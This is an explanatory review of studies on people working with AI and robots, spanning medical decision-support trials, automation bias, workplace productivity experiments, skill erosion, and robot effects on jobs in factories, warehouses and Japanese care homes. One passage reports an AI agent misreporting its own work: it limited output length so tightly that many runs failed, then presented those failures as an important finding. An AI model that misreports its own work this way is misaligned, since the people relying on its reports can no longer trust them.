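People advised by newer models can still do worse than the models alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from questions that general doctors had sent to specialists, and in 2026 added a randomised study of 101 American doctors. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those limited to ordinary references, but still scored below the best models alone. When doctors used the model, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left out its good suggestions. Adding all its suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans they actually wrote or the model's responses to them alone. The doctors therefore knew things that the model had left out, and synergy was possible.

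Better answers to written cases don't necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Some clinical officers, who see patients but aren't doctors, had a language model in their records system and others did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinical officer had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After statistical adjustment the estimate favoured the model, but it was still compatible with no effect. Failures were so rare that a benefit would have been hard to detect even if the tool was useful. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes another trial, in which a language model cleared by European regulators helped doctors to diagnose faster but not more accurately.

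### When people can question the machine

Most experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people a recommendation that they could accept or reject. In a conversation, people can also ask for the reasoning, point out a mistake or break a problem into parts. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

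People alone got 55.5 per cent of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and Llama alone 39 per cent. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and chatting with Llama by about 16, after adjusting for question difficulty. People did better with either model than that model did alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot simply have copied its answers. On questions that the person and the model would both probably have got wrong alone, the pair scored 4.6 percentage points higher than it would have by following the more accurate partner.

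The researchers then applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but could not reply to it. People with advice did better overall than people alone or the AI alone, but on every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without advice. Nearly all the gain came from following the AI when it was right. With one-way advice like this, synergy depends on how often the AI is wrong and on which questions.

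The conversation results look hard to reconcile with the pooled average of −0.35, especially for GPT-4o, which was clearly better than the people it worked with. One likely reason is that a person in a conversation can get a better answer out of the model, rather than just choosing between two finished answers. Another is that Riedl and Weidmann count any gain from the joint process as synergy, including a good choice of whose answer to use. A third is that a model that fails a question in a standard test may get it right when someone asks again or asks for the steps. A program that asked every question several times might achieve some of that gain without a person.

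The doctors in several of the trials could also converse with a model, and they still scored below it. They were writing open-ended plans and had often already settled on a diagnosis, whereas the participants in the chat experiment chose between a few options on questions that many of them could not answer. Conversation seems to make synergy possible but does not ensure it. Both models in the chat experiment are also old, and a newer model that answers nearly all such questions correctly leaves people little to add.

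Skill at working with AI differed from skill at answering the questions alone. The correlation between the two was 0.34, so some people who did poorly alone did well with a model. People did better with AI if their messages took account of what information the model had and what it still needed, but this habit did not reliably predict how well they did alone. The researchers used language models to rate the messages for this habit. They did not assign anyone to practise it, so teaching it might not produce the same benefit.

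### Too much trust and too little

People who get machine advice can make two opposite mistakes. One is automation bias, which means relying on the machine when it is wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges they knew to be reliable, and some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid took that action about 65 per cent of the time.

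Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on six invented cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice available to some of them. Those doctors scored significantly lower than the ones with error-free advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

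Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term in 2015. They asked people to predict how well business students would do, and let them stake a bonus on either their own predictions or those of a statistical model. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model's predictions chose the model. Only about a quarter did so after watching it make predictions, some of them wrong, although it was more accurate than they were. People seemed to forgive their own errors more easily than the model's.

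In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published in 2019, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, so aversion is not universal. One person can also accept wrong advice and reject correct advice in a single session. The dermatologists who gave up 17 correct answers for the system's wrong ones also kept 61 wrong answers when the system was right. Simply raising or lowering trust will therefore reduce one mistake and increase the other.

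Explanations often have this drawback. The dermatologists judged whether each of the system's citations supported its answer. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct answers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they saw no support. But when the system was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw none. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so other features of the answers may have contributed to the difference.

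Sarah Jabbour and colleagues varied explanations at random in a 2023 study that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed hospital patients with advice from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. Biased advice lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and by about 9 when the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. The small difference could be due to chance. The 2024 pooled analysis found no clear benefit from explanations either. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. This may be because language models give better explanations, or because the experiments differed in other ways.

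Telling people how each case turned out can also backfire. The forecasters in the 2015 experiment lost confidence in the model because they saw its results. In 1986 Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave students a rule that was right about 70 per cent of the time, and those who received no feedback on their answers used it more and did better than those who did. Each time people see such a rule fail, they are tempted to try something else. Feedback could still help them learn which kinds of case a machine gets wrong, but that takes many cases, and in much real work people learn the outcome late or never.

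Asking for the person's judgement first should prevent the machine's answer from influencing it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that this and similar ways of making people think reduced their reliance on wrong advice compared with only showing explanations, though people liked the most effective designs least. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group scored about 9 points higher.

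One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that when the doctor answered first, the model saw that answer before producing its supposedly independent analysis. The model's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when the doctor went first, and in 3 per cent when the model did. So asking the doctor first may have protected the doctor's judgement while making the second opinion less independent. Designers could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it sees the doctor's answer.

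### People who monitor an algorithm

People in the experiments so far were trying to get the right answer, but human oversight is often also meant to stop an algorithm from treating people unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a study published in 2025, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that developers had programmed to be fair.

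The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. Discrimination is also hard for a reviewer to see one applicant at a time, because a single refusal may look reasonable and the bias appears only when someone compares many decisions.

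Oversight can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that about a third of participants chose an imperfect model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three quarters chose it when they could adjust the forecasts slightly. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how such adjustments affect accuracy in an online experiment with 292 people, published in 2024. Given a choice between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person, participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Being able to monitor and adjust the predictions raised the algorithm's share by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, and participants were least likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were furthest from the truth.

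## Workplace experiments: knowledge workers using AI

Trials in real jobs are better evidence than laboratory experiments about whether AI makes labour more productive. Most laboratory experiments ask people to answer a set question, whereas employees juggle several tasks, decide for themselves when to consult AI, and produce work that someone pays for. Nearly all of these workplace trials compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, and few test the AI alone, so they measure augmentation rather than synergy.

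### Support agents, consultants and shopkeepers

The earliest large study, *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023), followed 5,179 customer support agents at a large software company. From late 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the company introduced in stages an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that read each chat and suggested replies. Agents who had it resolved about 14 per cent more issues an hour than those still waiting for it, and fewer of them quit. The company mostly did not choose at random who got it first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

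*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly assigned support agents to work with or without an AI assistant. The company had built the assistant in 2023 on its own Qwen language models. It diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution in a message that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as others to return with the same problem within three days. The assistant mainly changed the conversation itself. Agents replied faster and took more of the lead, while customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures.

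In spring 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked through 18 tasks in inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40 per cent higher. Other consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet was misleading unless they noticed certain details in the interviews. About 84 per cent of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with GPT-4. Graders preferred the AI users' written advice even when it was wrong.

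The researchers picked the second task because GPT-4 handled it badly, so the result shows that AI can harm good professionals' work, but not how often it does. They called the boundary between tasks AI handles well and tasks it handles badly a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Current models have moved that boundary a long way. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that AI is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that these weaknesses are harder to describe now that they no longer appear as simple errors and hallucinations. They are presumably also harder for a consultant to spot.

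Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied people whose decisions affected their own income. They gave 640 Kenyan small business owners either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and tracked revenue and profit. On average the adviser made no clear difference, because gains at businesses that had been doing well offset losses at those that had been doing badly.

### Software developers

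In early trials, Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as they typed. Across the three trials and 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found the opposite in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

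The study had only sixteen participants, and the confidence interval ran from tasks taking 2 per cent longer to 39 per cent longer. The developers also knew their code unusually well, so the AI had less to add, and they spent time reading its suggestions but accepted fewer than half. The gap between the time developers believed AI saved them and the measured effect may be the more lasting result, since it casts doubt on surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

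In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. It reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, but METR believed they understated the time saved. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR decided to redesign the study.

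These problems will affect other trials of current agents. A randomised trial needs some people to work without AI, and fewer will agree to do so as AI becomes more useful. Publication is also slow. The Alibaba paper appeared in 2026 but tested a system from 2023. The trials so far are better evidence of how people respond to machine help than of how much time a current agent saves.

### Who gains most

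The trials disagree about whether AI helps weaker or stronger workers more.

| Trial | AI tested | Weaker workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents, software company | GPT-3, from 2020 | 34% more issues resolved an hour | Little change |
| Support agents, Alibaba | Qwen, 2023 | Largest gains in speed and ratings | Lower ratings, more repeat contacts |
| Consultants, shoe tasks | GPT-4, 2023 | Scores up 43% | Scores up 17% |
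| Business owners, Kenya | GPT-4, 2023 | Revenue and profit about 8% lower | Revenue and profit about 15% higher |

The consultants' figures probably exaggerate the difference. They compare each person's score with AI to the same person's score on an earlier task without it. Some consultants scored badly on the first task through bad luck and would have scored better on the second even without AI. The Alibaba trial avoids this problem because it compares weak agents with equally weak agents who did not get the assistant.

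Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the AI assistant they studied spread the know-how of the best agents. Its developers trained it on past chats, with attention to those that went well, so a newcomer could send the kind of reply an expert would have written. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents gained little from advice based on what they already did.

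When an adviser offers several suggestions, the benefit depends on which one a person follows. Suppose every shopkeeper gets the same three ideas. One would raise monthly profit by $30, and the other two would each lower it by $15. A shopkeeper who recognises the good idea gains $30, one who picks at random gains nothing on average, and one who picks the most familiar-sounding idea may lose $15. Otis and colleagues at first suspected that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. Their later analysis put more weight on which advice owners followed. Weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners tended to act on suggestions that suited their business.

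AI tools can also hinder workers who already perform well. Alibaba's customer service agents handle several chats at once. When its top-rated agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues interpret this as a sign of disrupted routines, which is consistent with their evidence, but they did not test it by varying the agents' routines. The developers in METR's study may have lost time in a similar way.

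These explanations are reasonably consistent. AI narrows the gap between workers when they can use its output with little change, and widens it when they have to work out which parts are bad. Neither solo skill nor years in the job perfectly predicts who can do that, since the ability to work with AI seems to be partly a separate trait. This rule is only an interpretation of a handful of trials that differ in country, task and model, and nobody has tested it by giving the same workers both kinds of job. It suggests that better models will help weaker workers as bad advice becomes rarer, and that delegating whole projects to agents will favour people who can recognise when a plausible result is bad.

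### What people still contribute

By autumn 2026, AI could beat experts at part of a researcher's job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models chose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. Each model decided what to try and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times the efficiency, it would need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 23. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

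Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found much less impressive results when it gave six models work from its own office and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest with an average of 82 per cent, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

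In an earlier round in October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, where a competent colleague would have recognised a faulty set-up.

The main reason for the contrast is probably feedback. In TasteVal, the model received a score after each experiment, so it could keep trying whatever raised the score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model in Epoch's October round had one attempt at each of 11 tasks and had to judge for itself what a good chart or research plan looked like. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks to test the effect of feedback, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency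 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts always had scores, so they might also have done worse without them.

The two tests also use different standards. TasteVal rewards a model for doing better than a person, even if both are far from the best possible answer. Epoch counts 82 per cent as a failure, because an employee would still have to find and fix the errors. Epoch's list also leaves out some of what AI can do. In October it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an employer removes each task once AI can do it, AI will fail all the remaining tasks, however many it has already mastered.

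Even in TasteVal, people were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. People showed no such advantage in inventing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the models' submissions for components new to the research literature. It found none, and the experts' submissions contained none either.

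*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could devise a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain. The test was severe, because most human researchers given the same problem would not have found the method either. TasteVal does not cover the earlier step of deciding which problem is worth the effort. Anthropic has a test of this step, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers agree with the test's preferred choices about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. Agreement with experts is only a proxy for good judgement, because the preferred proposal might turn out to be the worse one.

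The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and reports how often human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Newer models have come out since.

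So people in late 2026 still contribute most where nobody has written down what a good result looks like. But these tests measure automation more than partnership. TasteVal barred its experts from using AI to design experiments, and Epoch's models had no human help, so neither test shows how much better an expert and a model would do together.

### Whether people will still be able to check

Someone who has never run an experiment is unlikely to notice that a model has run one badly. If using AI erodes the skills needed to check its work, or stops people from acquiring them, human oversight gets weaker even if the rules requiring it stay the same. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983 with little data, and researchers have now begun to measure the effect.

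The most-cited evidence on whether using AI weakens workers' own skills comes from four Polish clinics where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the video during some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them.

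Their data allow other explanations. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, which was 74 per cent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed too. A trial would separate these causes if it randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested them all without it.

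Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, though with school pupils. In autumn 2023 nearly 1,000 Turkish teenagers practised mathematics with their notes alone, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the notes-only group, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as that group. The exam followed soon after the practice, so it did not test whether the harm lasts. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but that might tempt pupils to copy even more.

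Beginners who use AI may never gain the skills that experienced staff lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn.

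The trial was small, and the quiz came right after the task. A developer in a real job might pick up the missing knowledge over the following months. But the trial may also understate the problem, because it tested a chatbot, and an agent that does the whole task leaves its user even less practice.

Losing a skill matters more for oversight than for output, because a person overseeing a machine needs the skill when the machine is wrong. Output may suffer little if the machine is better at the task and always available, as with long division. AI also doesn't always erode skill. When the support agents' assistant went down, those who had used it for some time kept much of their higher productivity, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. While using it, they still had to read each reply and decide whether to send it. The pupils with hints and the developers who asked for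 explanations also kept doing the thinking themselves.

People can also keep a skill but stop using it. Ni and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua that found workers often put in less effort as their AI improves. Retraining would not help with that, but mixing cases with known errors into their work and checking who notices them might.

### From one firm to the labour market

None of these trials can show how AI affects jobs or wages, because each holds fixed most of what determines them. If support agents resolve 14 per cent more issues an hour, the company needs about 12 per cent fewer hours of work unless demand for support grows, and the trial ends before anyone knows whether demand will grow.

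Effects on wages are even harder to observe. Workers with and without AI have the same employer and usually the same pay scale, so comparing them will miss any change that affects both. An expertise-levelling assistant, which quickly brings newcomers up to a veteran's standard, can raise weak workers' output the most while holding down or lowering the pay of strong workers whose output it doesn't change, whether or not they were in the group that got it. The trial also excludes people the firm never hires, including the young applicants who appear in employment records.

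In another experiment, published in 2025, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas in one-day workshops. Individuals with GPT-4 did about as well as pairs without it. The AI clearly augmented the individual's work, but it might also be a substitute for a partner.

The Kenyan trial comes closest to measuring a market outcome, because it tracked profits. But a shop with better advice may take customers from the shop next door. If the neighbour was also in the trial and had only the business guide, each sale that moved between them would be counted twice in the comparison, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other, even though total spending in the town had not changed.

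## Evidence from factories, warehouses and care homes: people working with robots

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, so economists can study how robots affected jobs and pay across whole towns and industries. No trial of office workers can measure effects that broad. The findings on robots may not apply to office software, because people and machines divide physical work differently from office work.

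### How physical work divides

A support agent can delete an AI's draft if it is wrong, but nobody can undo a robot dropping a nursing home resident. A robot therefore has to be right far more often than a drafting program before people will let it work unsupervised. Some tasks also require a robot to handle varied objects. A welding robot works on the same type of car door thousands of times, but a robot clearing a dinner table has to grip wet glasses, loose cutlery and leftover food in different ways.

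Safety also limits how fast a robot can move near people. The energy in a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy in a collision by three quarters but doubles the travel time. A cage that keeps people out lets the robot move at full speed, but then nobody can reach in to help it.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
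| Robot in a cage | Welds, paints or lifts at full speed | Loads parts and clears jams from outside |
| Shared workspace | Holds, fetches or fastens parts at limited speed and force | Fits parts that bend, vary or need a sense of touch |
| Goods brought to a picker | Carries shelves to a fixed station | Picks out each item and scans it |
| Remote assistance | Works alone until it meets a case it cannot resolve | Answers its question or takes over, often from another city |
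| Wearable support | Takes some of the load off the back or shoulders | Does the whole task |

Wearable supports are a clear example of augmentation. Michiel de Looze and colleagues reviewed laboratory tests in 2016 and found that unpowered supports reduced muscle activity by 10 to 40 per cent during lifting and holding. Some Japanese nursing homes use wearable aids to move residents, according to Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*.

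### Experiments on shared assembly

In an experiment that Julie Shah and colleagues at MIT published in 2011, people built structures from blocks with a robot. Some told the robot what to do at each step, while for others a planning program chose the robot's actions to keep the person from waiting. The program cut the person's idle time by 85 per cent. This result seems to be the source of a claim often repeated in articles about shared workspaces, that people and robots together are 85 per cent more productive than either alone. The experiment's figure was for idle time, not productivity. If someone waits for 20 seconds of a 100-second job, cutting the wait by 85 per cent saves 17 seconds and raises output by about 20 per cent.

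Lasota and Shah (2015) tested a robot that predicted where its human partner would reach and moved to avoid them. The 20 participants finished about 6 per cent faster than with a robot that did not adapt to their movements. The robot was idle for 17 per cent less time, and person and robot stayed 15 per cent further apart, so both safety and speed improved in this case.

Both experiments compared two ways of controlling a robot. Vaibhav Unhelkar, Ho Chit Siu and Shah (2014) compared a robot with a human assistant at fetching parts for a person doing assembly work. Handovers took longer with the robot, and people spent more time waiting.

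The robots in these experiments are now old. The experiments also cannot establish synergy, because none of them timed a person and a robot each doing the whole job alone. Even synergy in speed would be easy to achieve here, since a person and a robot can work at the same time. A factory manager would want to know whether a person and a robot outperform two people, and at what cost.

### Towns that lost jobs and firms that gained them

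The best-known estimate of how robots affect employment comes from *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They calculated how many robots each industry had added per worker, then gave each zone an exposure score based on the industries it had started with, so a zone with many car plants scores higher than one with many hospitals. To avoid mistaking a local boom or slump for an effect of robots, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict adoption in America. Before 1990, trends in the most exposed zones had not differed from those elsewhere.

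The final version, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. These national figures allow for the benefit that other areas get from buying cheaper goods. The researchers had to model this benefit because a comparison between zones cannot detect a gain that every zone shares.

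European studies of individual firms seem to show the opposite. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employed about 10 per cent more people, though wages made up a smaller share of their costs. In France, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found 598 adopters among 55,390 manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9 per cent. But across French industries, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot adoption was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment.

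An invented example shows how both can be true. Two firms each employ 100 people and sell 1,000 chairs a month. The first buys robots that cut the labour needed per chair by 30 per cent, and it lowers its price.

| | Chairs sold before | Workers before | Chairs sold after | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with robots | 1,000 | 100 | 1,600 | 112 |
| Firm without robots | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
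| Both | 2,000 | 200 | 2,100 | 162 |

The adopter grows by 12 per cent while the industry loses 38 jobs. The adopter ends up with 62 more workers than its rival, so comparing the two firms directly would exaggerate the gain, as with neighbouring shops in the Kenyan trial. Total employment would hold steady only if the adopter sold about 2,140 chairs without taking any more customers from its rival.

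Firms that expect to grow are more likely to buy robots, so some of their growth would have happened without them. The industry and area figures are a better guide than the firm figures to whether robots raise demand for labour.

These figures vary between countries and periods. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in local areas of Germany, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer, sometimes in a different role, while fewer young people entered manufacturing. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chung and Lee that applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to later American data and found that the effect on local employment eventually turned positive. There is therefore strong evidence for the American job losses in the years in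 which they occurred, but the effect of each robot on jobs is not fixed.

### Robots where carers are scarce

Japanese nursing homes provide the best evidence so far that robots can complement workers in the economic sense. Care work there is physically demanding and badly paid. In 2017 it paid an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Care employers that year advertised about twice as many jobs per applicant as employers in the rest of the economy.

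Homes that treat their staff well may be more likely both to keep them and to buy robots, so a simple comparison could overstate how much robots help retention. Eggleston and colleagues used differences in local subsidies to address this problem. Some prefectures paid half the price of a care robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and each decided in advance how many it would fund. A home's chance of getting a robot therefore depended partly on its location. In 2017, homes that adopted robots because of the subsidies had less trouble keeping staff and employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts. Stanford FSI's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan’s Aging Society* reports that homes with robots had 3 to 8 per cent more staff than homes without them, and that the additional staff were all non-regular employees, who usually have fewer benefits.

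Surveys from 2020 and 2022 show a similar pattern. The most useful robots were monitors, which tell staff what is happening in residents' rooms. A Cato Institute brief on this research reports that doubling a home's monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7, was associated with about 3 per cent more carers and nurses, or 1.2 people. Homes with more robots used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more. As robots took over part of the lifting and communication, staff put more effort into what *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, calls "human touch" tasks. These later results are correlations, because they don't use the subsidies to separate cause from effect.

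The setting helps to explain why robots did not replace carers. The government fixes the price of care and sets minimum staffing, and custodial homes are about 97 per cent full. A home with robots cannot undercut its neighbours as the chair maker did, and it can cut staff only to the legal minimum. Robots can make the job bearable, which matters because 14.3 per cent of carers who quit cited back pain. Because homes compete for workers, total employment rises only if robots keep people from leaving care altogether.

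### Warehouses: less walking and more picking

In older warehouses, pickers walk miles of aisles. In most of Amazon's newer ones, flat robots carry the shelves to pickers, who stand at stations. In 2020 Will Evans of Reveal, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the robots raised the expected pace from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. A picker could then have to reach for nearly 4,000 items in a ten-hour shift instead of 1,000.

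Evans also obtained internal records from 150 Amazon warehouses. Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries, meaning those that led to time off or lighter duties, was about 50 per cent higher at sites with robots. Amazon replied that it recorded injuries more thoroughly than other employers and was cautious about letting injured people return. It later published figures for 2022 that showed the opposite pattern, with 15 per cent fewer recordable injuries and 18 per cent fewer lost-time injuries at its robotic sites than at its other sites.

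Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied the injury records that employers file with the American safety regulator. They found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more minor ones at Amazon's robotic warehouses. Robots may remove the riskiest movement around the building and leave people repeating one motion at speed, which would explain both changes. The findings also suggest that the harm comes mainly from the pace, which managers set and could lower. A company that counts injuries per parcel may see an improvement even when a picker's risk per hour has gone up.

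The picker's job has survived because grasping assorted objects was hard for robots but is easy for most people and quick to learn. In the task model, that combination keeps people in work without raising their pay. It may not keep them in work for long. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents in which the robotics team hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033, while the company sold about twice as many products. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

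### What robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind tried a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using the model that Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The robot took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the figure applies to single brackets and the line needs one a minute, someone would have to correct about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. A robot with that error rate is useful beside a person but probably makes too many mistakes to work unattended.

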